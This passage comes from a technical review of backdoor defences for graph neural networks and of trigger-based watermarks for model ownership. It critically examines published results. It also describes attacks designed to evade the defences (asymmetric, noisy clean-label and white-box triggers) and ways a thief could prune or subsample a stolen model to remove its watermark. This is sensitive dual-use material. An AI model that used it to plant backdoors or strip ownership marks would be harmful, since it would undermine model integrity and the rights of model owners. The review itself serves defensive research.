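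The Bitcoin results are weak evidence. About 72% of the graphs belong to the non-target class, so a model that always predicted that class would have an ASR of zero and, if the test set has the same balance, a higher accuracy than any in the table. On all the datasets, the clean graphs used for the repair came from the test set, which would inflate the accuracy after the repair if those graphs were also scored.

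The defender has to choose how many nodes the recovered pattern should have. On AIDS, one node was too few, leaving an ASR of 23%, while the largest of the seven sizes tested reduced accuracy to 81%. Clean data from a different dataset with matching features worked almost as well as AIDS data against the backdoor, leaving ASRs of 9% to 13%, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 93%.

### Distillation with attention maps

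GraphNAD, the method in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, repairs a backdoored model without looking for the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor distorts the model's intermediate layers, even on clean graphs, and that a fine-tuned copy can serve as a guide for correcting them.

The teacher is the backdoored model after ten rounds of fine-tuning. GraphNAD then computes an attention map for each layer of the teacher and the student. For node $v$ in layer $l$, it is

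$$a^l_v=\frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\sum_{i}\big|F^l_{i,v}\big|^p,\qquad p>1,$$

where $F^l_{i,v}$ is the $i$-th number in the node's representation, $d_v$ is its number of neighbours and $d_{\max}$ is the highest such number in the graph. Raising the values to a power makes strong responses stand out, which should include those of neurons that serve the backdoor. The degree term brings in the graph's structure and gives well-connected nodes more weight.

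After scaling the maps to the same length, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_l\big\|a^l_{\text{teacher}}-a^l_{\text{student}}\big\|+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean graphs. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ compares how the representations change from one layer to another in the two models, which gives the student more to learn from each graph. By default, both weights are 1.

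The clean data again amounted to 3% of each dataset. The ranges cover SBA, GTA and Motif-Backdoor.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 43–96% | 1.5% | 68–73% | 69–73% |
| COLLAB | 77–92% | 0.5–0.7% | 80% | 74–78% |
| AIDS | 78–100% | 0.6% | 98–99% | 97–99% |
| Fingerprint | 92–100% | 0.8–3.5% | 60–62% | 59–60% |

These results are much better than those of plain fine-tuning, and it is not obvious why. Fine-tuning on 5% of PROTEINS left GIN, the default model, with an ASR of 42%, so a teacher trained on 3% probably still contains much of the backdoor. The student learns only from this teacher and clean labels, with no triggers in its training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attention maps magnify small differences between the backdoored and the fine-tuned model. That may be right, but it would require the student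 to become far cleaner than its teacher.

As with DShield on PubMed, the ASR of 1.5% on PROTEINS is lower than expected even from a clean model, given an accuracy of only about 71%. The repair may have made the model less likely to predict the target class.

The results for the older defences are another reason for caution. The GCleaner and GraphNAD papers share several authors, including Jiale Zhang, and some rows of their COLLAB results are identical. Yet against GTA on COLLAB, randomized smoothing left an ASR of 45% in the GCleaner paper and 99.5% in the GraphNAD paper.

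### Masking edges during unlearning

Both of these methods need clean graphs. Lin, Li and Wang (2024) argue in *MADE* that clean graphs are too expensive to collect, and use only the poisoned training set. Their method therefore suits a defender who trains the model rather than one who receives it from someone else.

MADE first sorts the training graphs into suspicious and clean sets. It gives each graph a homophily score, the average cosine similarity across its edges, and treats graphs more than one standard deviation from the mean as suspicious. On the AIDS dataset, graphs poisoned by the GTA attack averaged 0.85 and clean ones 0.98. After brief training, MADE adds the graphs with the lowest loss to the suspicious set and those with the highest loss to the clean set. With GTA on AIDS, 82% of the suspicious graphs were poisoned, compared with 34% of those ABL selected using loss alone.

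Training the model to reject whole suspicious graphs would also destroy useful knowledge, because most of each poisoned graph is ordinary. When Lin and colleagues tried this on PROTEINS, removing the backdoor completely cost more than 15% in accuracy. MADE instead learns a mask for the edges. A small trainable layer turns the representation of node $i$ into a vector $p_i$. The 90% of nodes whose vectors are most similar to their neighbours' count as clean, and the weight of an edge is

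$$m_{ij}=\begin{cases}A_{ij} & \text{if both nodes count as clean,}\\ \cos(p_i,p_j)\,A_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a suspicious graph, training lowers the probability that the masked model gives to the graph's label, which is probably the target class. For a clean graph, it minimises

$$\ell\big(f(A,X,m),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(A,X,m)-f(A,X)\big\|,$$

so the mask should make little difference there. The finished model also applies the mask to new inputs. For node classification, MADE skips the learned mask and cuts off the suspicious nodes directly.

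Lin and colleagues compared MADE with fine-tuning and with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which switches off neurons that, when slightly disturbed, make the model misbehave. Each cell gives ASR and then accuracy, averaged over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. The attack was GTA on the first three datasets, which contain whole graphs, and UGBA on the last two.

| Defence | AIDS | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | Cora | Flickr |
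|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 96% | 100%, 68% | 100%, 36% | 90%, 80% | 85%, 44% |
| Fine-tuning | 90%, 95% | 91%, 73% | 32%, 29% | 77%, 82% | 38%, 29% |
| ANP | 100%, 96% | 100%, 71% | 98%, 42% | 52%, 79% | 27%, 49% |
| ABL | 33%, 90% | 46%, 49% | 27%, 17% | 68%, 74% | 23%, 28% |
| MADE | 3%, 94% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 40% | 2%, 76% | 0%, 41% |

Pruning neurons had no effect on GTA and only moderately weakened UGBA. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, ABL was no more accurate than guessing. MADE had the lowest attack success rate on every dataset, but some models lost much more accuracy than the averages suggest. GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on Cora, and a GCN's fell from 82% to 72% on PubMed.

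The mask acts on edges, so it suits structural triggers. Its effect on a feature trigger in graph classification is less clear. Weakening an altered node's edges stops its features from spreading, but the node still contributes its own representation when the model pools all the nodes into one vector. The unlearning loss would have to counter that contribution.

### Purification in federated graph learning

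In federated learning, no party sees all the data, so nobody can sort the training graphs as MADE does. A central server could inspect the models participants send in, but privacy technology may prevent it from seeing them individually, and the participants may not trust the server. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) gives the task to the participants instead.

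In GBHinder, each honest participant keeps a record of what its own model learned earlier as a trusted anchor. After downloading the shared model, the participant trains it on local data, with a penalty for internal representations that depart from the anchor. This should block backdoors planted by other participants. A fixed anchor would also block everything useful the others had learned, so the participant gradually mixes the shared model's knowledge into it, selecting what appears benign.

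Zhu and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% with high accuracy on the main task. Unlike Yang and colleagues' vote at prediction time, GBHinder tries to remove the backdoor during training, but it offers no certificate. It also depends on the selection step, because the participant would come to trust a backdoor that entered the anchor slowly enough.

### Wrong explanations and triggers without a common pattern

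The examples from Downer and colleagues suggest that an explainer can miss the trigger even when the backdoor works. One likely reason is that GNNExplainer searches for any small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. If three of a trigger's six edges are enough, the size penalty favours leaving out the other three. Message passing also spreads the trigger's influence to ordinary neighbours, which may then look important.

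Gradients have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues found that gradients concentrated on the trigger in a backdoored image classifier, but were almost the same size for trigger and clean nodes in a backdoored GNN. They therefore designed MADE to learn its mask instead of using gradients.

GCleaner uses gradients successfully despite this finding, perhaps because it does not need them to locate the trigger. Its third loss term only requires the heat map to stay the same when the recovered pattern is added. The choice of explainer still matters for GCleaner. Against SBA on AIDS, heat maps from GNNExplainer raised the ASR from 13% to 17%, while those from Grad-CAM lowered it to 7%.

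GCleaner is also less sensitive to errors in its first stage, which uses an explainer to find unimportant nodes. The ASR after unlearning was between 2% and 7% with three explainers. With random positions it was 15% to 31%, even though the recovered patterns fooled the backdoored model in at least 82% of cases. A pattern can therefore activate the target class without being close enough to the real trigger to be worth unlearning.

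The other difficulty is that attacks such as GTA and TRAP tailor the trigger to each input, so there may be no single pattern to recover. GCleaner looks for a common effect instead. Its generator can also produce a different subgraph for each graph, as long as the resulting representations are similar. This worked against GTA, with an ASR of 7% or less on all four datasets. However, GTA may be an easy case, because its triggers are often nearly identical, according to SimGuard's measurements on node classification.

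Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case on AIDS by training the backdoored model to give triggered graphs dissimilar representations. As they strengthened this requirement, the attacker could no longer achieve both high ASR and high accuracy. They explain that the attack depends on triggered graphs resembling the target class, so it cannot also push them far apart. They concede that the recovered pattern then becomes an ordinary adversarial disturbance, and that unlearning it does not fully remove the backdoor.

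That argument is weaker if the target class is varied, because triggered graphs could then resemble different members of it. It is also weaker if the attacker uses several target classes, because the search might recover a pattern for only one of them. GraphNAD avoids the problem because it doesn't recover a trigger, but it depends on fine-tuning having started to remove the backdoor from the teacher. Both repair methods were designed for triggers in whole graphs, and Zhang and colleagues describe node classification as an open problem for GCleaner.

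## PRAETORIAN and attackers who know the defence

Most filters look for a property that attackers can learn to disguise, such as unusual features. PRAETORIAN, which Yang, Tang and colleagues proposed in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026), instead looks for the influence that a trigger needs in order to work. (Fan Yang is not the Yang of the federated defence.) To flip the prediction for a target node, a trigger must outweigh the evidence from the node's own features and its clean neighbours. This influence can come from many nodes together or from a few powerful ones. PRAETORIAN has a score for each case and, like RIGBD and CoGBD, needs only the poisoned training graph.

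### Two scores for every node

The *internal-correlation* score measures how easily a model can guess a node's features from its surroundings. PRAETORIAN trains an autoencoder that hides the features of a random 10% of nodes and learns to rebuild them from the rest of the graph. It then hides each node $i$ in turn, compares the rebuilt features $x'_i$ with the true ones and computes

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,\,x'_i)\big)^{3}} .$$

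A node is suspicious if its score is high, meaning that its hidden features are easy to predict. If three trigger nodes are near-copies of each other, as SimGuard's measurements suggest they often are, the hidden features of one can be predicted from the other two. Outlier detection and CoGBD instead suspect nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, but their autoencoders can see the node's own features. DPGBA's triggers look like ordinary data, but they are predictable enough to score highly here.

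For the *external-influence* score, PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, masks the features of node $i$ and measures how far the predictions for its direct neighbours move:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j,\,p_j^{-i}\big) + \mathrm{JS}\big(p_j,\,p_j^{-i}\big)\Big).$$

Here $p_j$ and $p_j^{-i}$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking. KL is the divergence that RIGBD uses, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is a symmetric, bounded variant of it. RIGBD drops edges to find unstable target nodes, whereas this score points to the trigger nodes that influence them.

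To combine the scores, PRAETORIAN searches for poisoned nodes with each score separately. It then multiplies each score by both the number of target nodes and the number of trigger nodes found in that score's search, and adds the two results.

This rule gives a score more weight when it flags many nodes, even if they are false alarms. It still worked better than equal weights on PubMed, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% over four attacks, compared with 5.2%.

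### From scores to a cleaned model

PRAETORIAN turns the combined scores into a list of poisoned nodes as follows.

1. It raises the scores to at least the third power, so that large ones stand out, and passes them along the edges in the manner of message passing. A trigger node's high score then reaches the target node it is attached to. Edges between training nodes are left out, which keeps high scores from spreading among clean ones.
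2. It tests whether the training nodes' scores form two separate groups. If they don't, it flags nothing and trains normally.
3. It sorts the scores and cuts the list at the largest gap within the top 10%. If the highest scores were 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 2.1 and 1.9, it would flag the first three nodes.
4. It groups the flagged nodes by label and ignores groups of fewer than five. If one group remains, its label counts as the target class. PRAETORIAN then goes through the sorted list from the top and keeps the nodes with that label, until it meets several nodes in a row with other labels.
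5. It searches the surroundings of these target nodes for trigger nodes with similarly high scores.

The second step should prevent false alarms on a clean graph, but Yang and colleagues report no test of that. The fourth step allows for several target classes, whereas RIGBD assumes one. But an attacker who spread ten poisoned nodes over three target classes would leave every group below the minimum size that PRAETORIAN counts. Yang and colleagues chose that minimum because a backdoor normally needs repeated examples, so such an attack might fail anyway.

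The final model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{remaining}} \ell\big(f(v_i),\,y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{flagged}} \ell\big(f(v_j),\,c_j\big),$$

where $c_j$ is the suspected target class for node $j$. The first sum uses the graph without the flagged nodes. The second is the unlearning term, which uses the poisoned graph and trains the model to avoid the target class there. RIGBD applies a similar term to target nodes only, while PRAETORIAN includes the trigger nodes.

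### The main test

Yang and colleagues tested SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, with three-node triggers by default. They poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in PubMed, 160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv. The table shows their results averaged over the four graphs.

| Defence | ASR, SBA | ASR, GTA | ASR, UGBA | ASR, DPGBA | ASR, all | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
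| None | 53.9% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 85.01% | 67.89% |
| GNNGuard | 20.9% | 12.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 35.05% | 66.37% |
| Outlier detection | 43.8% | 48.3% | 27.9% | 92.7% | 53.19% | 65.44% |
| RIGBD | 26.2% | 68.7% | 47.0% | 79.6% | 55.40% | 66.39% |
| Prune | 28.1% | 33.2% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 62.33% | 65.25% |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.55% | 68.83% |

PRAETORIAN had a much lower average attack success rate (ASR) than the other defences. Its highest ASR for any combination of attack and dataset was 3.7%, for UGBA on PubMed. Its average accuracy was 0.62 points below the 69.45% of an ordinary GCN trained on the clean graphs. The largest drop was for GTA on Cora, from 83.6% to 76.9%, but the attack itself caused most of it.

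The comparison puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Outlier detection and Prune ran only during training, although both can also filter triggers at prediction time. RIGBD's 55% is far above the 0.3% or less reported in the RIGBD paper. Yang and colleagues averaged five runs but don't report how much the results varied.

Some of the near-zero rates are also weak evidence that the model recovered. On PubMed, an ordinary GCN gets about 15% of nodes wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the two wrong classes, about 7% of the nodes from other classes would be assigned to the target class without any attack. PRAETORIAN's ASR there was between 0.3% and 3.7%, so training with the unlearning term probably makes the model avoid the target class when a trigger is present, as with DShield. Yang and colleagues do not report how often triggered nodes are classified correctly. On Flickr,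 the ASR was zero for all four attacks, but clean accuracy was only 43% to 46%, hardly better than always guessing the largest class.

Computing the scores took about 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv and 12 minutes on PubMed.

### What each part contributes

On average, PRAETORIAN detected 95% of the poisoned target nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. Removing the flagged nodes and retraining normally still left an average attack success rate of 66.07%.

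Missed nodes cannot fully explain the 66% average ASR. In seven of the 16 combinations of attack and graph, PRAETORIAN found at least 99% of both kinds of node. Even if removal had not lowered the ASR at all in the other nine, the ASR in these seven would have to average about 52% for the overall average to reach 66%. So these triggers often work on a model trained on almost none of them, and more often than earlier measurements on clean models suggest.

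With unlearning, by contrast, detecting a few poisoned nodes can be enough. When PRAETORIAN used only the internal score against GTA on PubMed, it found 15.5% of the poisoned nodes, and the ASR still fell to 1.7%. The RIGBD paper reports a very similar result for DPGBA. False alarms do more harm than missed nodes. On PubMed, flagging a fixed 1% of nodes instead of using the gap caught 97% of the poisoned target nodes, but only 19% of the flagged nodes were poisoned, and the ASR was 66%.

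The two scores cover different attacks, as these averages over the four graphs show.

| Score used | ASR, SBA | ASR, GTA | ASR, UGBA | ASR, DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal correlation only | 5.7% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 1.0% |
| External influence only | 16.0% | 0.1% | 26.6% | 57.9% |

GTA's influence often comes from a single node, which is easy to find with the external score. DPGBA's trigger nodes tend to be densely linked, and masking one leaves the others in place. How well each score works also depends on the graph. With the internal score alone, UGBA's ASR was 54% on PubMed and 0.2% on OGB-arxiv. With the external score alone, it was 4% and 99% respectively. Attack generators learn to attach their triggers differently on different graphs. DPGBA, for instance, used one edge to the target node on Cora and three on OGB-arxiv.

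The design of the autoencoder also has some effect. PRAETORIAN normally uses a GAT, and replacing it with a GCN raised SBA's ASR on Cora from 0.1% to 9.3%.

### What the theory proves

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a strong trigger cannot hide from both sides of their analysis. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the model's output for a target node when the attacker adds only the part $S$ of the trigger to a clean graph. They split this change into *Harsanyi dividends*, an idea from game theory:

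$$\Phi_S = \Delta(S) - \sum_{R\subsetneq S}\Phi_R .$$

The dividend of a single node is its effect when added alone. The dividend of a pair is whatever the two nodes do together beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger groups. The single-node dividends add up to the external influence $EI$ and all the others to the internal correlation $IC$, so the whole trigger $T$ has the effect $\Delta(T) = EI + IC$. The theorem is that

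$$\|\Delta(T)\| \ge \Theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|EI\| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta \;\;\text{or}\;\; \|IC\| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta .$$

This is correct, but it is true of any vector that is the sum of two others, because if both parts were shorter than $\Theta/2$, the sum would be shorter than $\Theta$. The proof doesn't depend on how a GNN works. It also puts no limit on the influence of clean nodes, so it can't show that a trigger will stand out from them.

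The measured scores also differ from the quantities in the theorem. Exact dividends would require testing every subset of a trigger that the defender hasn't found yet, and Yang and colleagues describe their scores as proxies. The difference can be large. Suppose a trigger has two nodes, each of which raises the score of the target class by 5 on its own, and together they also raise it by 5. Then $EI$ is 10 and $IC$ is −5, both well above the theorem's limit of 2.5 in magnitude. But masking either node leaves the target class's score unchanged, because the other node still raises it by 5, so the external score can stay low. If the two nodes have unrelated features, the autoencoder cannot predict one node's features from the other's, and the internal score is low as well.

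PRAETORIAN's premise that a trigger has to flip a prediction applies when the model is used, but it may not hold during training. Clean-label poisoning doesn't need to flip any prediction in the training graph, which is the graph that PRAETORIAN inspects.

### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues built five kinds of adaptive attack, four of which are in the table. The ranges in the first three rows come from varying the number of poisoned nodes, and those for the asymmetric attack from varying the trigger strength.

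| Attack | What it is meant to weaken | ASR, no defence | ASR, PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-node clean-label, DPGBA | both scores | 54–81% | 0–18.1% |
| Single-node clean-label, UGBA | both scores | 90–94% | 0–6.8% |
| Single-node clean-label, both combined | both scores | 22–49% | 0.6–13.9% |
| White-box, partial knowledge | the detector's representations | 72% | 3% |
| White-box, full knowledge | both scores and the cutoff | 98% | 0% |
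| Asymmetric | detection in the training graph | 73–91% | 0% |
| Multi-target, DPGBA and UGBA | grouping by label | 90% and 96% | 0% and 2% |

**Single-node clean-label triggers.** A single-node trigger has no other trigger nodes that could reveal it. With clean labels, the poisoned node already belongs to the target class, so masking the trigger barely changes the prediction. PRAETORIAN handles either difficulty when it occurs alone. On Cora, it cut the ASR of single-node DPGBA triggers with false labels from 75% to 0.1%, and that of two-node clean-label triggers from 80% to 0.1%. Against single-node clean-label triggers with ten poisoned nodes, it found only 26% of the trigger nodes and cut the ASR from 54% to 18.1%. With 40 poisoned nodes, it cut the ASR to 0.4%.

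The defence was therefore weakest against the smallest attack, and Yang and colleagues didn't try fewer than ten poisoned nodes. It is also unclear how much of the 18.1% is due to the backdoor, because in the RIGBD paper a GCN trained without any DPGBA triggers still put 35% of the triggered Cora nodes in the target class, although those triggers could have more than one node. According to the paper, this attack was also run on PubMed, but the tables seem to cover only Cora.

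**Noisy triggers.** This attack resembles the two-node example above. It starts from SBA and adds random noise to the trigger nodes, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, so that no node helps predict another. It uses clean-label poisoning and links every trigger node to the target, so that no single node matters much.

On Cora, the ASR stayed at or below 20% with up to 40 poisoned nodes. To push it above 80%, the attacker needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average. On PubMed, an ASR of 80% took about 640 poisoned nodes or triggers of about 50 nodes, but clean accuracy fell by only about two points, which a defender could easily overlook. This result does not fit the abstract's general claim that a successful attack lowers clean accuracy by more than 10 points.

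Yang and colleagues argue that counting neighbours would expose such an attack. This is convincing for a node that suddenly gains 50 neighbours, but less so for 640 nodes that gain a few each. An outlier detector or MAD's check on feature spread should easily catch features with that much noise, so a defender might benefit from running one of those alongside PRAETORIAN.

In the partial white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's architecture and trains DPGBA's generator against a similar GAT, so that trigger nodes and clean nodes have similar representations. In the full white-box attack, the attacker trains against a copy of the defence model. The first detection then missed two of the three nodes in each trigger but caught the third, and passing the scores along the edges exposed the whole trigger.

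Although the ASR was zero, clean accuracy after the defence was 68%, lower than the 72% without it and about 15 points below that of a GCN on the clean graph. An attacker who only wanted to make the model unreliable would therefore have succeeded. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on a clean graph and tested it on the poisoned one, where its accuracy was 66%. The trigger nodes evidently disturb predictions for clean nodes at test time, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent.

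**Asymmetric triggers.** The attacker weakens the triggers in the training graph and uses them at full strength later. The attacker removes each node of a five-node trigger from the training graph with probability $p$, and multiplies the features of the remaining nodes by $r^q$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the most extreme setting, $p=0.9$ and $q=10$, about 59% of the poisoned nodes would lose their whole trigger, and the remaining features would shrink to a ninth or less of their strength on average. The ASR without a defence was still 73%. The model has so little to learn from in this setting that the full-strength trigger probably misleads it directly, much as it would mislead a model without a backdoor. PRAETORIAN found 65% of the poisoned target nodes and reduced the ASR to zero.

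Grouping by label worked well when attackers used several target classes, and PRAETORIAN found at least 92% of the poisoned nodes. Each class must have had enough poisoned nodes to pass the threshold of five.

PRAETORIAN's designers also devised all of these attacks, and they acknowledge that other strategies are possible. Yu and colleagues likewise devised the five adaptive attacks they tested on DShield, and they report that none succeeded, including mixtures of false-label and clean-label poisoning. An outsider might try attacks that these tests don't rule out, such as a clean-label attack with five poisoned nodes, or redundant trigger nodes with varied but ordinary-looking features.

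### Triggers in a node's own features

All the attacks in the paper and its appendices, including the adaptive ones, add trigger nodes. None changes only features, as SPEAR does, and RIGBD failed against SPEAR in the tests by Pan, Chen and colleagues. The theory formally includes changed features, but the scores do not seem well suited to them. SPEAR's altered features no longer match the node's surroundings, so the autoencoder should reconstruct them badly, which PRAETORIAN treats as evidence that the node is clean. The external score measures a node's effect on its neighbours but excludes the node itself, which is SPEAR's target. An altered node might still influence its neighbours enough to be flagged, but this would need testing.

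The comparison also leaves out DShield, CoGBD and *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which are all said to handle both kinds of trigger. *LoSplit* is based on the observation that a model's loss on poisoned target nodes settles unusually early in training, whether the trigger is in the edges or the features.

No independent test of PRAETORIAN seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later attack papers have tested other defences and found worse results than the defences' own papers report. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) describes an attack that builds chemically plausible poisoned molecules. RIGBD and PGNNCert weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. *BadGCL* (2026) describes an attack on GNNs that keep learning as new data arrive. It reports that strong purification stopped the attack only by changing the graph so much that ordinary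 message passing also suffered.

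## Watermarks made from triggers, and attempts to remove them

PRAETORIAN and most other defences against backdoors in node classification need the training graph, so someone who has stolen only the trained GNN cannot use them. Tests of watermarks therefore mostly use older, simpler methods.

### How an owner marks a model

For graph classification, Xu and colleagues offer two ways to make marked training examples. Both start from a secret pattern with a fifth as many nodes as the average graph. On NCI1, a set of molecules with about 30 nodes each, the pattern has six nodes. The method allows any random pattern, but the main tests use one in which every node connects to every other.

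- The owner can put the pattern into real training graphs. The owner picks graphs from classes other than the target class, rewires some of their nodes to match the pattern and gives the graphs the target label. Node features stay the same. This is almost exactly what the SBA attack does.
- The owner can also generate artificial graphs of average size and density, insert the pattern and give them the target label. No real graph then carries a false label.

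For node classification, the owner leaves the edges unchanged and uses a feature trigger, setting 20 features of each marked node to one fixed value (35 for GraphSAGE) and changing the node's label. A node in Cora has 1,433 features, so the trigger covers about 1.4% of them. By default, the owner marks 15% of the training data in both tasks.

Xu and colleagues chose a feature trigger because many GNNs train on the same graph they later classify, and a structural trigger would alter that graph. An earlier scheme by Xiangyu Zhao, Hanzhou Wu and Xinpeng Zhang (2021) used a random graph with its own features and labels as the watermark. According to Xu and colleagues, this scheme works only for node classification and only if the model trains without seeing the test nodes. They also report that as the share of marked data rose, the earlier scheme's watermark accuracy fell to 79% on Cora and 38%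 on CiteSeer, while their own method's accuracy approached 100%.

The owner embeds the watermark by training a normal model, then continuing to train it on the marked examples. When the marked examples are made from real graphs, the owner also includes the unmarked originals to limit the loss of performance on the model's ordinary task. The table gives ranges over all the datasets and GNN designs in the main tests. "Innocent models" are GNNs trained without the watermark.

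| Where the pattern is | Watermark accuracy, marked models | Same queries, innocent models | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs | 83–98% | 0–23% | 2.3–3.9 points |
| Artificial graphs | 93–98% | 20–56% | at most 0.9 points |
| Node features | 96–99% | 0–11% | at most 1.0 point |

The claim that the watermark lowers accuracy by less than one point therefore holds only for the last two versions. Artificial graphs have a different disadvantage. A model without the watermark has learned nothing like them, so it classifies them almost at random, and with two classes it gives the expected label about half the time.

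### From matching answers to an ownership claim

Xu and colleagues train ten marked and ten innocent models for each setting and compare their watermark accuracies with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages:

$$t=\frac{\bar{\alpha}-\bar{\beta}}{\sqrt{s_\alpha^2/10+s_\beta^2/10}} .$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}$ and $\bar{\beta}$ are the average watermark accuracies of the marked and innocent models, and $s_\alpha^2$ and $s_\beta^2$ are their variances. For one GNN design on NCI1, with the pattern in real graphs, the averages were 96.0% and 7.6%. The resulting $t$ was 45.8, above the 2.12 needed for significance at the 5% level.

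That result shows that marked models differ from innocent ones as a group, but not whether a particular suspect is a copy. To judge this, the owner compares the suspect's watermark accuracy with a threshold, which was between 48% and 53% for node classification. Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep the rates of both false claims and missed copies below one in 10,000. They estimated these rates by assuming that watermark accuracies follow a normal distribution, because ten models of each kind are too few to measure such rare errors directly.

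A binomial calculation shows how many matching answers an owner would need. Ten innocent GATs on Cora gave the expected label for between 1% and 11% of the marked nodes. Suppose the owner cautiously assumes the highest of these rates, $p_0=0.11$, and sends 30 secret queries. The probability that an innocent model gives at least $k$ matching answers is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{30}\binom{30}{i}\,p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{30-i}.$$

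For $k=12$ this is 0.00004, so an owner who claims ownership at 12 or more matches would be wrong about once in 25,000 tests. A copy with the usual watermark accuracy of 96% would almost always reach 12 matches. If a thief had reduced the copy's watermark accuracy to 50%, it would still reach 12 about 90% of the time.

With artificial graphs on NCI1, the highest match rate for an innocent model was 56%. The owner would then need 27 matches out of 30 for a similar false-claim rate of 0.00006. A copy whose intact watermark has 94% accuracy would miss that threshold about 10% of the time. The owner would therefore need more queries, and a thief would not have to damage the watermark much to avoid a claim.

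The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful because all the queries contain the same pattern and an innocent model may give many of them the same answer. The rate $p_0$ also comes from models that the owner trained, and a rival's innocent model may differ from these in design and training data.

More basically, the owner must choose the queries before seeing the suspect's answers. A dishonest accuser could try thousands of inputs on somebody else's model, keep 30 that the model happens to misclassify in the same way and present them as a secret watermark. All 30 would match, and the binomial formula would give a tiny but meaningless probability. Downer, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider this ambiguity a fundamental weakness of watermarks that rely on misclassification. In *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection*, they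 propose putting the watermark in the explanations of a model's predictions instead.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and imitation

To test how well the watermark survives, Xu and colleagues give the thief half of the test data. That is a sixth of all the graphs in graph classification and 40% of the nodes in node classification, much more than the 3% that GCleaner and GraphNAD use to repair a model.

The thief can fine-tune the stolen model on these data, or prune it by setting the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Fine-pruning prunes the model and then fine-tunes it. The thief can also use distillation, which trains a new GNN of the same design to imitate the stolen model. Each cell gives watermark accuracy and then accuracy on the model's ordinary task. The NCI1 model has the pattern in real graphs.

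| Treatment | Cora, GraphSAGE | CiteSeer, GraphSAGE | NCI1, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97%, 84% | 99%, 75% | 89%, 75% |
| Distillation | 99%, 82% | 99%, 74% | 88%, 79% |
| Fine-tuning | 99%, 84% | 99%, 75% | 89%, 75% |
| Pruning, 50% of weights | 98%, 82% | 94%, 80% | 84%, 63% |
| Pruning, 80% of weights | 42%, 78% | 16%, 73% | 63%, 54% |
| Fine-pruning, 80% of weights | 36%, 72% | 17%, 62% | 90%, 72% |
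| *Threshold for a claim* | *48%* | *49.5%* | *44%* |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the watermark, but in the GraphNAD paper it removed much of GTA's backdoor from the same GNN design, GIN. The two experiments used different triggers and datasets, and the intensity of the fine-tuning may also have differed. A thief can fine-tune harder, so a test at one setting is weak evidence that the watermark is safe.

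The watermark's survival through distillation is also surprising, because the ordinary data that the new model learns from should rarely contain the pattern. In graph classification, watermark accuracy never fell by more than five points. Xu and colleagues suggest that distillation reduces overfitting, but that does not explain how the new model learns a response that hardly appears in its training data.

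Xu and colleagues conclude that a thief cannot prune the watermark away without considerably reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. The NCI1 results in the table support this, but the CiteSeer results do not. On CiteSeer, pruning 80% of the weights cut watermark accuracy to 16%, far below the threshold, and lowered task accuracy by less than two points. The true loss may be larger, because the unpruned model's task accuracy was 75%, oddly lower than the 80% measured after pruning 10% of the weights. On Cora, pruning 80% of the weights also erased the watermark, and task accuracy fell by about six points.

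Graph classification had a similar exception. On COLLAB, with a GIN model and the watermark pattern placed in artificial graphs, pruning 60% of the weights lowered watermark accuracy from 93% to 44%, below the threshold of 62.5%. Task accuracy fell by five percentage points.

A thief would not see the watermark accuracy, so they could not tell when the watermark was gone. But they could measure task accuracy on the stolen test data and keep pruning while it stayed acceptable, which would have removed the watermark on CiteSeer.

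### Randomized subsampling

Randomized subsampling, which Zhang and colleagues tested against SBA, takes a vote over random parts of an input and requires no change to the stolen model. Xu and colleagues applied it by removing random nodes in graph classification and setting random features to zero in node classification.

Xu and colleagues admit that reducing the number of features works against the watermark for node classification. Watermark accuracy fell significantly as they kept fewer features, while task accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model. If the thief keeps 20% of the features, on average only four of the trigger's 20 altered feature values remain in each sample. The information needed for the ordinary task survives better because it is spread over many more features and over the node's neighbours. Xu and colleagues leave a more robust watermark for node classification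 to future work.

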